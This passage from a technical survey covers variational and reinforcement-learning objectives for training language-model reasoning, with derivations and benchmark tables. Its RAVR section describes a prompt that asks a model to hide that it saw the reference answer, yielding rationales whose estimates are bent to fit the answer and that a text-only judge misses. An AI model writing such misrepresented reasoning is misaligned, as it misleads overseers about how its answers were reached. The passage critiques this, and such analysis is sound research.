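The training data were Bespoke-Stratos-17k, a set of 16,710 mathematics and programming problems with long rationales from DeepSeek-R1 or QwQ-32B-Preview. Starting from Qwen3-4B-Base, the average scores were:

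| Model | Five mathematics tests (%) | Five code, science and knowledge tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 21.4 | 18.3 |
| Fine-tuned on the original rationales | 51.4 | 40.4 |
| Variational Reasoning without the hint | 48.2 | 37.8 |
| Variational Reasoning | 55.7 | 46.1 |

In mathematics, the gain over fine-tuning on the original rationales was 4.4 points here, 4.2 for Qwen3-8B-Base and 1.7 for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. On the harder tests, the lead grew with more attempts per problem, which suggests that training didn't make the rationales too uniform.

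Without the hint, when the initial reasoning model rather than q wrote the additional rationales, the result was worse than the baseline. Lee, Lee and colleagues found the opposite in their mathematics experiment, where showing the model the answer did the harm. But their prompt asked the model to argue toward the answer, whereas q had learned from rationales written without it. Their Qwen3-8B was also already strong, while the fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter model got only about 27% on AIME 2024. On many hard problems, all eight of its unaided attempts may have been wrong. Hints would then help mainly by supplying correct rationales that weren't otherwise available.

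### When one sample takes all the weight

The weights are exact in theory, but on long texts a few rationales can dominate, as the previous section noted. Take four rationales of 5,000 tokens each, all leading to the right answer, whose likelihood ratios have slightly different average factors per token:

| Average factor per token | Share of the weight, full ratio | Share of the weight, per-token ratio |
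|---|---|---|
| 0.990 | 0.00003% | 24.96% |
| 0.991 | 0.004% | 24.99% |
| 0.992 | 0.6% | 25.01% |
| 0.993 | 99.3% | 25.04% |

This problem is called weight degeneracy. The trainer generates four rationales, but the model learns from only one. The rationale with the largest weight may be no better than the others, since a difference of 0.001 per token can come from wording alone. Generating more rationales helps little, because the most extreme one still tends to dominate.

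Zhou and colleagues therefore replace the full ratio with its geometric mean per token, which is the ratio raised to the power 1/(number of tokens). They acknowledge that this lowers the variance but introduces some bias. As the last column shows, it also almost removes the ratio from the calculation. A rationale that leads to a correct answer twice as often as another now gets about twice the weight, unless their per-token averages differ greatly.

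The bias matters most where the correction was most needed. In the previous section's example, a model that could see the answer wrote half derivations and half announcements. The exact weights, 1.52 for derivations and 0.02 for announcements, restored the posterior's 98.7% share of derivations. If each rationale has 5,000 tokens, the per-token weights are 1.0001 and 0.9992, which leave the mixture almost exactly half and half. The weights therefore give only a little protection against hindsight, and most of it must come from training q on unaided rationales.

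### How far the experiments follow the theory

Variational Reasoning's main experiments depart further from the bound. For each problem, the trainer keeps only the generated response with the highest weight, together with the original rationale from the stronger model. This replaces a weighted average over eight samples with a single sample, which resembles rejection sampling with a hint. The per-token ratio regains some influence because it breaks ties between rationales that are equally likely to give a correct answer. In the half-and-half example, picking the best of eight would select a derivation more than 99% of the time. In real text, ordinary variation in wording could easily hide a gap as small as 0.0009.

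A smaller experiment, on 1,000 problems, followed the algorithm more closely by training on all eight weighted responses to each problem. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's mathematics average rose from 40.4% with the original rationales to 45.4%. Performance also seemed to improve as the number of responses increased from 1 to 32. This experiment is better evidence for the weighted objective than the main results, although it still used the per-token ratio.

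Training also ran for only one round. The full algorithm would alternate, with the improved reasoning model producing better examples for q, and q then producing better rationales for the reasoning model. One round isn't enough to tell whether that process would keep improving or drift toward shortcuts.

Finally, the rationales were not really unobserved, since both the initial reasoning model and the final training set used rationales from DeepSeek-R1 or QwQ-32B-Preview. The experiments therefore show that the method can add to a collection of good rationales, but not that it could learn to reason from questions and answers alone.

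### Tighter bounds can starve the sampler

An older result about variational training supports using separate objectives for the two models. *Tighter Variational Bounds are Not Necessarily Better* (Rainforth, Kosiorek and colleagues, 2018) examines the signal-to-noise ratio of the gradients, which is the size of the average gradient divided by the standard deviation of its estimates. As the number of samples K in the importance-weighted bound increases, this ratio eventually grows in proportion to √K for the main model but shrinks in proportion to 1/√K for the posterior q.

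This happens because, with enough samples, the bound approaches the true log-likelihood whatever q is, so improving q makes less and less difference. In the three-rationale example, replacing the prior with the better q from the first section (0.5, 0.4 and 0.1) raises the one-sample bound by 0.144, the two-sample bound by 0.066 and the three-sample bound by 0.041. With K samples, the signal for q falls in proportion to 1/K, but the noise falls only in proportion to 1/√K. Going from 1 sample to 100 therefore cuts the signal to a hundredth and the noise to a tenth, which leaves the signal-to-noise ratio at a tenth of its original value.

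Adding samples therefore makes the training signal for q less reliable, which is worse than just wasting computation. Averaging several separate bounds, each with few samples, improves the ratio for both models. Rainforth and colleagues also found that as K grows, the average gradient for q points toward reducing the variance of the weights, a desirable target if noise doesn't overwhelm the gradient. They suggest that an intermediate K may be best.

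They confirmed the predicted rates on a simple 20-dimensional Gaussian model, where they could calculate the right answer. The ratio for q declined from the first additional samples, while the ratio for the main model fell at first and then recovered at large K.

Their theorem assumes that a sample is a smooth function of random noise, so a gradient can pass through it. Text doesn't satisfy this, because a small change in the noise either leaves a token unchanged or replaces it. So the exact rate may not hold for rationales, though the bound still becomes less sensitive to q as K grows. Zhou and colleagues avoid the problem by using the importance-weighted bound only for the reasoning model and forward KL for q.

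### RAVR and the charge of hindsight

Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *RAVR*, use a single model for both roles. With only the question in its prompt, it acts as the prior, and with the reference answer added, as the posterior. Training maximizes an ELBO in which the reward for an answer-conditioned rationale is its improvement over unaided ones:

reward = max(0, log p(y|x,z) − average of log p(y|x,z′) over unaided rationales z′)

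The method subtracts a KL term that brings the two distributions closer, and multiplies this term by the same reward so that the model learns most from the most helpful rationales. It also keeps training the model on unaided rationales.

If the label has probability 0.1 after a typical unaided rationale and 0.99 after one written with the answer in view, the reward is log 0.99 − log 0.1 = 2.29, whether the rationale derived the answer or merely asserted it. Lin and colleagues rely on the prompt and the KL term to discourage assertions. The prompt requests a first-person monologue that reads as a genuine discovery and never hints at having seen the answer. This makes the style closer to unaided reasoning, but it also requires the model to misrepresent how it wrote the text.

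The motivating experiment used 50 questions that Qwen3-1.7B had failed in all eight attempts. The model then wrote explanations after seeing the answers, and GPT-5 judged more than half of them to be correct and free of any sign that the model knew the answer. Lin and colleagues conclude from an example that the model didn't take shortcuts to fit the answer. The question asked which renewable energy source has the highest capacity factor, meaning its actual output as a share of its maximum. Unaided, the model estimated 80–90% for hydroelectric power and 50–60% for geothermal, and chose hydroelectric. After seeing that the answer was geothermal, it estimated 40–60% for hydroelectric and at least 60–70% for geothermal.

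The new estimates moved in the direction the answer required, though Lin and colleagues describe them as more accurate. Nothing would prompt a model without the answer to revise them. In the working before the monologue, the model writes that the reference answer is geothermal and that it needs to figure out why. The monologue omits this, and GPT-5 found no sign there of reliance on the answer. A judge that reads only the final text can detect an open admission of using the answer, but not an estimate chosen to fit it.

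The accuracy gains were uneven. Training on general questions raised Qwen3-1.7B's score on GPQA-Diamond to 40.9%, compared with 35.0% for GRPO and 35.4% for DAPO, a variant of GRPO. The average gains across six tests were smaller: 44.8% versus 43.5% for GRPO after training on general questions, and 45.0% versus 44.3% for DAPO after training on mathematics. Removing the KL term slightly improved results on the mathematics data, so the transfer from posterior to prior doesn't explain the gain there. In the version published in 2026, Lin and colleagues extended the tests to 11 benchmarks and three models.

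Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Multimodal Continuous Reasoning via Asymmetric Mutual Variational Learning* that RAVR's posterior can use the answer as a shortcut, and that the prior then learns to imitate reasoning that depends on information it won't have. They divide the posterior's average into a part that depends on the question and a shift that depends on the answer. In their analysis, training the prior to match the posterior makes the prior absorb the average shift.

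Their remedy, AMVL, uses two KL terms. KL(q ‖ prior), where q is the posterior, updates only the prior and moves it toward q. KL(prior ‖ q) updates only the posterior and penalizes it for assigning low probability to what the prior would produce. (Li and colleagues call this second term reverse KL, although it averages over the prior and not over q.) The penalty is large when the posterior is both narrow and far from the prior. For example, if the prior is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the posterior is normal with mean 2 and variance 0.25, KL(q ‖ prior) is 2.3 and KL(prior ‖ q) is 8.8. They prove, under a linear approximation, that the second term reduces the leaked shift but doesn't eliminate it.

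AMVL's latent variables are eight vectors, not text, so its results apply only loosely to written rationales. On V*, which tests finding details in images, accuracy was 82.7% with only the term that trains the prior and 84.3% with both terms, a difference of three questions out of 191. Adding the second term made no difference on HRBench4K, which uses high-resolution images, and raised the score on HRBench8K, which uses larger images, from 67.8% to 68.5%.

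Li and colleagues' criticism of RAVR is plausible but untested, since their main comparisons don't include RAVR. It also understates one safeguard. Lin and colleagues intend their KL term to restrain the posterior as well as train the prior, whereas Li and colleagues' proof concerns a term that leaves the posterior unchanged. But the capacity-factor example does show the kind of hindsight Li and colleagues describe. Lin and colleagues don't appear to have replied to the criticism.

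According to *Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning*, sampling rationales from the question alone and rewarding the probability of the reference answer makes exploration inefficient, and the rationale may not fit the answer that follows it. The paper's method combines rationales sampled with and without access to the answer.

### What the experiments measured

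Almost all of the evidence for these methods is accuracy. None of the main experiments tests faithfulness, for example by altering a step in a rationale and checking whether the answer changes accordingly. Hu and colleagues do examine the rationales, which is how they found PPO's invalid calculator calls. Like Sun and colleagues, they also measure the variety and likelihood of sampled text. Zhou and colleagues' main results cover training stability and accuracy with one or several attempts.

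Lin and colleagues come closest to examining hindsight. Besides using GPT-5 as a judge, they counted how often answer-conditioned rationales contained the phrase "reference answer", and found that it became rarer during training. This shows that the model got better at following the instruction to hide the answer, but not that its rationales depended less on the answer, which Peng and colleagues' measures could have tested. Lin and colleagues also found that the trained model wrote "wait" less often and "therefore" more often than one trained with GRPO, and interpret this as less hesitation. The same pattern would appear if the model had become more confident without becoming more accurate, and they didn't measure calibration.

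Neither did the others. Li and colleagues use "calibration" differently, to mean the fit between prior and posterior. Hu and colleagues say their method doesn't address miscalibration, because it improves sampling and leaves the model's knowledge unchanged. They suggest using several sampled rationales to measure uncertainty. In their movie-review test, a 7–3 vote among ten rationales could serve as a confidence of 70%, but they report only which answer won the vote, not how often 7–3 majorities were right.

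## JEPO: training without a second model or an answer checker

The methods in the previous section rely on a trained sampler, a prompt that contains the answer, or both. Tang and colleagues at Meta developed JEPO (Jensen's evidence lower bound policy optimization), which needs neither. It sets the approximate posterior equal to the prior and maximizes the Jensen bound from the first section. The model writes a rationale from the question alone, and the trainer then computes the probability that the same model assigns to the reference answer given that rationale. No program has to check a generated answer, so the reference can be a whole proof.

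### A gradient in two parts

The Jensen bound is the sum of p(z|x) log p(y|x,z) over all rationales, where y is the reference answer. Both factors depend on the model's parameters, so the product rule gives

Σ ∇p(z|x) × log p(y|x,z) + Σ p(z|x) × ∇ log p(y|x,z)

Since ∇p(z|x) = p(z|x) ∇ log p(z|x), both sums are averages over rationales that the model samples:

average of [log p(y|x,z) × ∇ log p(z|x) + ∇ log p(y|x,z)]

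These are the policy gradient and the supervised term from the first section. Without a rationale, only the supervised term would remain, and JEPO would be ordinary fine-tuning.

The reward is a log-probability, which is never positive, so without a baseline the policy gradient would lower the probability of every sampled rationale, though it would lower the good ones less. JEPO therefore samples n rationales per question and subtracts from each one's reward the mean reward of the other n − 1. Subtracting this leave-one-out baseline doesn't change the expected update, because the baseline doesn't depend on the rationale being scored.

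### Several rationales under one logarithm

The multi-sample version averages the n probabilities before taking the logarithm, which gives the importance-weighted bound with q equal to the prior. Writing pᵢ for p(y|x,zᵢ), the update is

Σ [log (mean of all n p's) − log (mean of the other n − 1)] × ∇ log p(zᵢ|x) + ∇ log (mean of all n p's)

A rationale now gets credit for how much it raises the group's average. Suppose the model samples each of the first section's three rationales once. The table shows each rationale's advantage, which is its reward minus its leave-one-out baseline. The last column uses the probability itself as the reward.

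| Rationale | p | Single-sample JEPO | Multi-sample JEPO | Plain probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is correct | 0.6 | +0.320 | +0.014 | +0.025 |
| A is longer | 0.95 | +1.009 | +0.377 | +0.550 |
| B is more polite | 0.2 | −1.328 | −0.284 | −0.575 |

Only the ratios within a column are comparable, because the single-sample update averages over rationales and the multi-sample update sums over them. The largest single-sample JEPO update lowers the probability of "B is more polite", while the largest multi-sample update raises the probability of "A is longer". The tighter multi-sample bound doesn't do more to favor the good reason, "A is correct". It favors "A is longer" over "A is correct" by a factor of 26, compared with 22 for plain probability and 3 for single-sample JEPO.

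The multi-sample version also changes the supervised term. Single-sample JEPO trains on the answer equally after all three rationales, while multi-sample JEPO weights them in proportion to p, which gives 34% to "A is correct", 54% to "A is longer" and 11% to "B is more polite".

### What the training run actually optimizes

Tang and colleagues made several practical changes, most of which move the update away from the gradient of the bound:

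- A response without the phrase "the final answer is" gets a penalty of 10, and the JEPO loss skips it.
- The trainer divides the advantages by their standard deviation and clips them to between −1 and 1.
- The supervised term has its own weight, from 0 to about 0.01 for short answers and about 1 for long ones.
- A small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.001, keeps the model near its starting point.

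Dividing by the standard deviation discards information about how much the choice of rationale matters. A question where the answer's probability varies between 0.50 and 0.51 gets about as strong an update as one where it varies between 0.05 and 0.95. After this division, the advantages in the table's multi-sample column become about +0.05, +1 and −1. With the supervised weight at 0, the model no longer trains directly on the reference answer, which serves only to score rationales.

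### Experiments on mathematics and proofs

Tang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, sampling four rationales per question. On MATH, they compared JEPO with reinforcement learning that checked answers using Sympy, a computer-algebra program. With the smaller model, the checked rewards gave the highest accuracy on the training problems, but multi-sample JEPO did about as well on the test problems. With the larger model, JEPO reached 70% accuracy on the test problems, slightly higher than the checked rewards. The model trained with JEPO had also moved further from the starting model.

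Single-sample JEPO did noticeably worse in training than the multi-sample version. Both used four rationales, so the amount of sampling can't explain the difference. Tang and colleagues also varied the number of samples from 1 to 8, and more samples gave higher training accuracy for the same KL divergence from the starting model. That comparison is harder to interpret because more samples also require more computation. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* describes a similar effect with checked answers, where extra samples improve the objective itself as well as reducing noise.

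The second dataset was about 22,000 math problems from the Numina collection. Sympy couldn't verify at least 40% of the answers, such as the statement that x² + (a − 1)x + 1 ≥ 0 for all real x, so training on checked answers had a usable signal for only part of the data. For evaluation, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model judged the answers that Sympy had rejected, with a majority vote over five judgments. On this combined score, JEPO improved faster than training on checked answers and ended slightly higher, especially on the problems that Sympy couldn't verify. On the Sympy score alone, training on checked answers did slightly better. A hybrid did well on both scores by using the checked reward when at least one of the four attempts passed and JEPO otherwise.

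The third dataset contained 58,088 proofs, and the only measure was how well the model predicted held-out reference proofs. At both model sizes, JEPO did better than supervised fine-tuning after the same number of passes through the data and in the final result. But each JEPO pass takes more compute, since the model generates four rationales per proof. Nobody graded any generated proofs, so the result doesn't establish that the models became better at proving things.

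The supervised term mattered much more here than on MATH. Cutting its weight to 0.01 made the model improve much less, and removing it made the model level off at a worse result. Tang and colleagues suggest that a rationale for a proof is only an outline, so the model still has to learn to write out the proof.

### LaTRO and VeriFree

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Hidden Reasoners*, had already trained models with a very similar objective. Their method, LaTRO, adds a penalty for rationales that p₀, a frozen copy of the starting model, would seldom write:

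reward = log p(y|x,z) − β × log [p(z|x) / p₀(z|x)]

Tang and colleagues prove that with β = 1, this is a lower bound on the probability of the answer when the rationales come from p₀. The penalty somewhat protects readability, but Chen and colleagues set β to only 0.05 on GSM8K. LaTRO raised accuracy on GSM8K by an average of 12.5 points across three models, from 3.3 for Llama 3.1 to 19.5 for Mistral 7B. It also beat fine-tuning on worked solutions by an average of 9.6 points. These figures are somewhat inflated because Chen and colleagues chose the checkpoint with the best test accuracy for both methods. On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, the average gain was about 1 point.

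VeriFree, from Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, drops the logarithm:

reward = p(y|x,z)

If only one wording is correct, this equals the expected 0–1 reward from the first section, but with less noise because the trainer doesn't sample the answer. The training set had about 61,000 questions from many subjects, all with answers shorter than seven tokens. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, VeriFree raised Qwen3-8B-Base from 59.8% to 67.2%, while training with a separate model as the checker raised it to 65.9%. The two methods were level for the 1.7-billion-parameter version.

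VeriFree also multiplies the supervised term by p(y|x,z). In the VeriFree paper, Zhou and colleagues object to the fixed weight of 1 that JEPO and LaTRO give this term. If a rationale ends with "a total of 7 apples" and the reference answer is 6, the supervised term still trains the model to write 6, which teaches it to ignore its own reasoning. The objection applies fully to LaTRO and single-sample JEPO. Multi-sample JEPO gives that rationale little weight if another in the group leads to 6. But its weights always add up to 1, so a group of four bad rationales still trains the model to give the right answer after them.

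### What the logarithm punishes

Suppose "B is more polite" made the rater's choice almost impossible, with a probability of 0.002 instead of 0.2. The model would then agree with the rater 49% of the time instead of 55%. The advantages, measured against the average reward under the prior as in the first section, would change as follows:

| Rationale | Log, p = 0.2 | Log, p = 0.002 | Plain, p = 0.2 | Plain, p = 0.002 |
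|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is correct | +0.24 | +1.62 | +0.05 | +0.11 |
| A is longer | +0.70 | +2.08 | +0.40 | +0.46 |
| B is more polite | −0.86 | −4.08 | −0.35 | −0.49 |

The penalty for "B is more polite" becomes almost five times as large with the logarithm, but only 1.4 times as large with plain probability. The logarithm also treats the two other rationales almost alike, because avoiding the worst rationale now matters more than choosing between them. This is a drawback for preference data, because if a rater clicked the wrong response, the rationales that most convincingly supported the right one get the heaviest penalty. JEPO's clipping makes these penalties much smaller.

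*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough comparison of these rewards so far. The experiments used 3-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen models, and the mathematics results are averages over two runs. The table shows the Llama results on MATH with four rationales per question. Greedy accuracy is measured on the model's most probable answer, and sampled accuracy on an answer drawn at random from the model's distribution. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts the reference answer, and 1 is perfect.

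| Training | Greedy accuracy (%) | Sampled accuracy (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked answers | 42.1 | 40.3 | 19.7 |
| Plain probability (VeriFree) | 40.5 | 38.0 | 13.0 |
| Log-probability (single-sample) | 40.6 | 31.8 | 2.3 |
| Multi-sample JEPO | 43.2 | 35.9 | 3.4 |
| Answers only, no rationales | 14.4 | 10.0 | 2.6 |

The four rewards give nearly the same greedy accuracy but different perplexities. Lowering a right answer's probability from 0.01 to 0 barely reduces a reward based on plain probability, but it greatly reduces one based on the logarithm. A model trained with the logarithm therefore keeps some probability on every plausible answer. Its sampled answers are more likely to be wrong, but it is less often confidently wrong. That should help calibration, although perplexity doesn't measure calibration directly.

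Kwiatkowski and colleagues conclude that JEPO's extra complexity isn't worthwhile, since its greedy accuracy is about the same as that of the simpler log-probability reward. But when they measured sampled accuracy, JEPO led in all four combinations of model and dataset, by 3.5 to 6.2 points. This would be expected if the multi-sample update behaves more like plain probability. Tang and colleagues evaluated their models with sampled answers, which may be why the multi-sample version looked clearly better to them.

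For long answers, the reward needs to use the logarithm of the probability. If each token of a 200-token proof has a probability of 0.5, the whole proof has a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁰. A rationale that raises each token's probability to 0.51 improves the log-probability by about 4, but the plain probability is still practically zero. This is why VeriFree learned almost nothing from proofs in the experiment by Kwiatkowski and colleagues. *GeneralThinker (2026)* also uses the log-probability of the reference answer as a reward, because a checker's right-or-wrong verdict carries so little information.

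### When the answer ignores the rationale

The Jensen bound is exact when every rationale the model writes gives the answer the same probability. This can happen because the rationales are all equally useful or because the model ignores them when it answers.

The original three-rationale model has a marginal likelihood of 0.55 and a Jensen bound of −0.749. A model that ignored its rationale and gave each response a 50% chance would agree with the rater less often, but its bound would be higher, at log 0.5 = −0.693. The single-sample objective therefore ranks the worse model first. The two-sample bound ranks them correctly, because it is −0.667 for the original model and still −0.693 for the other. Drawing more samples weakens the incentive to ignore the rationale but doesn't remove it.

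Researchers found a similar problem, called posterior collapse, in text autoencoders. These models encode a sentence as a vector, the latent variable, and a decoder reconstructs the sentence from it. As *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language (2018)* explains, a decoder that also receives the preceding words can predict the next one well without the vector. The KL term in the ELBO penalizes any information in the vector, so the objective favors a vector that carries no information and a decoder that works as an ordinary language model.

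*Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders (2019)* distinguishes inference collapse, in which q equals the prior, from model collapse, in which the true posterior equals the prior. JEPO has inference collapse by design, and its bound is exact only when model collapse also occurs. A tighter bound might not prevent model collapse. According to *Preventing Posterior Collapse with Levenshtein Variational Autoencoder (2020)*, training can get stuck in a collapsed solution even when it maximizes the exact marginal likelihood.

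Kwiatkowski and colleagues measured something very close to collapse on proofs. The table gives the average log-probability per token of the reference proof for the Llama model, estimated from one rationale and from 32:

| Training | One rationale | 32 rationales | Rationale length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.2871 | not measured | 474 |
| Plain probability (VeriFree) | −1.2859 | −1.2850 | 470 |
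| Log-probability (single-sample) | −1.1124 | −1.1124 | 9 |
| Multi-sample JEPO | −1.1104 | −1.1102 | 34 |
| Answers only | −1.1127 | no rationale | 5 |

The lengths include formatting, which accounts for the 5 tokens in the last row. Training with the log-probability reward almost eliminated the rationale, and the model then predicted proofs about as well as one trained without rationales. The estimates from 1 and 32 rationales agree, so it hardly matters which rationale the model samples. For JEPO on MATH, where rationales were 326 tokens long, the two estimates were −1.23 and −0.79, so the choice of rationale still mattered a great deal.

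The rationales may have shortened mainly for reasons other than the bound's preference for agreement among them. Before training, longer rationales for a given question tended to go with lower log-probabilities of the reference answer, so the policy gradient favored short ones from the start. The untrained model also predicted a proof better directly after the question than after a rationale. Kwiatkowski and colleagues tried teaching the model beforehand to write reference proofs after its own rationales. The rationales then settled at 100 to 200 tokens, but the model still predicted proofs no better than with ordinary fine-tuning. Penalties for short rationales, or for drifting from the starting model, also preserved the rationales but made the predictions worse. They suggest, among other explanations, that a long answer gives the model room to reason internally as it writes, so it doesn't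 need a separate rationale.

These results conflict with those of Tang and colleagues, whose JEPO models beat fine-tuning on proofs. Kwiatkowski and colleagues point out that Tang's experiment trained about ten times longer, with larger batches and a lower learning rate. It also used larger models. But Tang and colleagues give no rationale lengths for the proofs, and they note that pairing the same answer with different rationales adds variety to the training. That variety could reduce overfitting even if the rationales contained nothing useful. Comparing estimates from one and many rationales would help to show whether the rationales themselves produced the gain.

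Tang and colleagues saw a milder version of the problem on MATH, where a large supervised weight led to overfitting. They attribute this to the model memorizing the answer regardless of the rationale before it. Collapse can also happen without a likelihood reward. *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks (2026)* reports that rationales shrank toward zero length after about 70 steps of training on subjective labels with ordinary outcome rewards, because guessing the label directly earned at least as much reward. Preference labels are often subjective in the same way.

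If the answer doesn't depend on the rationale, the rationale can't be a faithful account of how the model reached that answer. An empty rationale at least makes the problem obvious. Penalizing short rationales could hide it, since the model might write plausible text that has no effect on the answer.

### One exact wording

All these rewards depend on the probability of one wording of the answer. Suppose the reference answer is "1/2". After a sound rationale, the model writes "0.5" 90% of the time and "1/2" 5% of the time. After a flawed one, it writes "1/2" 20% of the time and is otherwise wrong. A checker that accepts both forms gives average rewards of 0.95 and 0.20. JEPO gives log 0.05 = −3.0 and log 0.20 = −1.6, so the flawed rationale gets the higher reward. The supervised term can correct this for short answers by teaching the model the dataset's usual notation, but a proof has too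 many valid versions for this to work.

In principle, the trainer could add up the probabilities of all correct wordings, but Tang and colleagues think this would generally take too much computation. They recommend rewarding checked answers wherever a good checker exists. In their Numina experiment, training on checked answers raised accuracy without making the exact wording of the reference answers more probable. When Zhou and colleagues added equivalent answers to VeriFree's mathematics training data, accuracy improved only slightly.

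*Checking the Checkers (2026)*, a review of errors in reward signals, concludes that VeriFree avoids the false positives of model-based checkers but has the false negatives of exact matching. It reports better results for RLPR, which averages the probabilities of the reference answer's tokens instead of multiplying them. One unexpected word therefore lowers the score less, though correct paraphrases still get too little credit. On general questions, judged against human labels, RLPR's score ranked a correct response above an incorrect one about 90% of the time, compared with 69% for a model-based checker and 61% for a rule-based one.

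*Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward (2026)* has the model write its own answer, and sets the reward to the probability that the model would then produce the reference answer. A model that has written "0.5" should assign "1/2" a fairly high probability, so the sound rationale in the example would regain most of its credit. But this method relies on the same model to recognize equivalent answers, so a wrong answer that it treats as equivalent may also get credit.

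## Reinforcement learning from checked answers and what it does to rationales

A program that recognizes every correct form of an answer removes the wording problem, because the trainer no longer has to compute the probability of one reference string. The model writes a rationale and an answer, and the program gives a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this section, p is the model's accuracy on a question, meaning its probability of answering correctly, averaged over the rationales it might write.

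### GRPO

The best-known algorithm is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. It samples a group of responses to each question and gives each response an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The update then makes each response more or less likely in proportion to its advantage, as in the policy gradient from the first section. If one response in a group of eight is right, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the right response has an advantage of +2.65 and each wrong one has −0.38. If seven are right, each of them has an advantage of +0.38 and the wrong one has −2.65.

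If all eight responses get the same reward, the standard deviation is zero and there is nothing to learn from comparing them. This happens 43% of the time when accuracy is 0.1 or 0.9. Implementations typically skip such questions, according to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026). GRPO also clips updates that would change a response's probability too much, but the following derivation leaves out clipping.

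### A step toward the posterior

In the *Variational Reasoning* paper, Zhou and colleagues show what this training does to the distribution of rationales. Write p(correct|x,z) for the probability of a right answer after rationale z. The expected reward is the sum of p(z|x) p(correct|x,z) over all rationales, which is p. Counting only the effect on which rationales the model writes, its gradient is

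∇p = Σ p(z|x) p(correct|x,z) ∇ log p(z|x)

By Bayes' rule, p(z|x) p(correct|x,z) equals p times the posterior probability of z given a right answer. Therefore

∇p = p × average of ∇ log p(z|x), with z drawn from the posterior

Now freeze the posterior at its current value and consider KL(posterior ‖ prior). Only the log p(z|x) inside it still depends on the parameters, so its gradient is minus the average above. This gives

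∇p = −p × ∇ KL(frozen posterior ‖ prior)

Each plain policy gradient update moves the model's rationales toward its own current posterior, at a scale of p, the model's accuracy. Maximum likelihood uses log p as the objective, which divides the gradient by p and makes the scale 1. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the reward, √(p(1−p)), so its scale is √(p/(1−p)). At an accuracy of 0.1, the scales are 0.1 for the plain policy gradient, 0.33 for GRPO and 1 for maximum likelihood. At 0.9, they are 0.9, 3 and 1.

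Both reinforcement learning methods therefore have a scale nine times larger on the easy question than on the hard one. This difference is why Zhou and colleagues claim a bias toward easier questions, as mentioned in the first section.

### How real the bias is

The scales alone don't determine the size of the update, because the KL gradient they multiply also changes with p. If each rationale leads to a definite answer, KL(posterior ‖ prior) is −log p, which is 2.30 at an accuracy of 0.1 and 0.11 at 0.9. On the easy question, the model's distribution over rationales is already close to the posterior, so training has little left to change.

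A simple model makes this concrete. Let one parameter s control accuracy on a question through p = 1 / (1 + exp(−s)). The gradient of p is then p(1−p), and the KL gradient has size 1 − p. Multiplying by the scale gives the actual size of each update:

| Objective | Scale at p = 0.1 | Scale at p = 0.9 | Update at p = 0.1 | Update at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
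| GRPO | 0.33 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Maximum likelihood | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The plain policy gradient and GRPO push equally hard on both questions, and hardest on questions of medium difficulty. They favor easy questions only relative to maximum likelihood, which strongly favors hard ones. The same correction applies to STaR. In this model, a question with a 2% success rate gets about a fifth of the push of one with a 90% success rate, not 1/45. Real questions share parameters, so these numbers are only a guide.

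GRPO does put more weight on questions that the model almost always answers correctly. At an accuracy of 0.99, its update in the simple model is 0.10, compared with about 0.01 for the other two objectives. *SoftmaxGRPO* (2026) criticizes GRPO for this and proposes a temperature that adjusts the weighting between those of the plain policy gradient and maximum likelihood.

Researchers disagree on whether the weighting matters much. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that each method maximizes some increasing function of p. The function is p itself for the plain policy gradient, approximately the arcsine of √p for GRPO, and approximately log p for rejection sampling. (Zhou and colleagues give rejection sampling a scale of p because they add up all the correct responses, while Davis and Recht average over them.) A model that could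 answer every question perfectly would maximize all of these functions, and Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of them to plain p.

But real models don't become perfect, and the weighting affects how quickly they improve. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) analyzes an idealized single question and finds that GRPO's weighting reaches a target accuracy in the fewest updates. When the analysis also counts the compute used for sampling, the best weighting for hard questions is closer to that of maximum likelihood.

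### Policy gradients as EM

Xu (2026), in *An Expectation-Maximization Perspective on Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, derives a policy gradient from EM by replacing the probability of the label with the reward. The E-step weights each combination of question, rationale and answer by its probability times its reward, so with a 0–1 reward only the successes remain. The M-step trains the model to make the weighted text more likely. Xu proves that if the E-step is exact and the M-step improves the lower bound, the expected reward never falls.

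Xu's objective is the log of the average accuracy across questions, whereas TRICE maximizes the average of each question's log accuracy. Xu's posterior therefore covers questions as well as rationales. If two equally common questions have accuracies of 0.1 and 0.9, rationales for the easier one make up 90% of that posterior. This is how EM can reproduce the plain policy gradient's scale of p instead of maximum likelihood's scale of 1.

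The practical algorithm, EM Policy Gradient, departs from the theorem. It samples from the latest model, transforms the rewards, subtracts a baseline, and makes several updates on the same samples without correcting for changes in the model. Starting from Qwen2.5-7B, it scored 0.888 on GSM8K and 0.742 on harder MATH problems, compared with 0.867 and 0.730 for GRPO. With a 14-billion-parameter model, GRPO was slightly ahead on the harder problems. In one comparison GRPO scored only 0.004, which looks like a failed run and is little evidence about the value of EM.

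### Training on the log-probability of success

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* introduces MaxRL, which aims at the average of log p over questions. The change to GRPO is small:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group mean

When one response in eight is right, it now gets +7 and each wrong one gets −1. GRPO's advantages of +2.65 and −0.38 have the same ratio. The two algorithms therefore give the responses within a group the same relative weights, and differ only in how much weight they give the group as a whole.

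A group with no right response still produces no update, so MaxRL only approximates the log. The exact gradient is an infinite sum:

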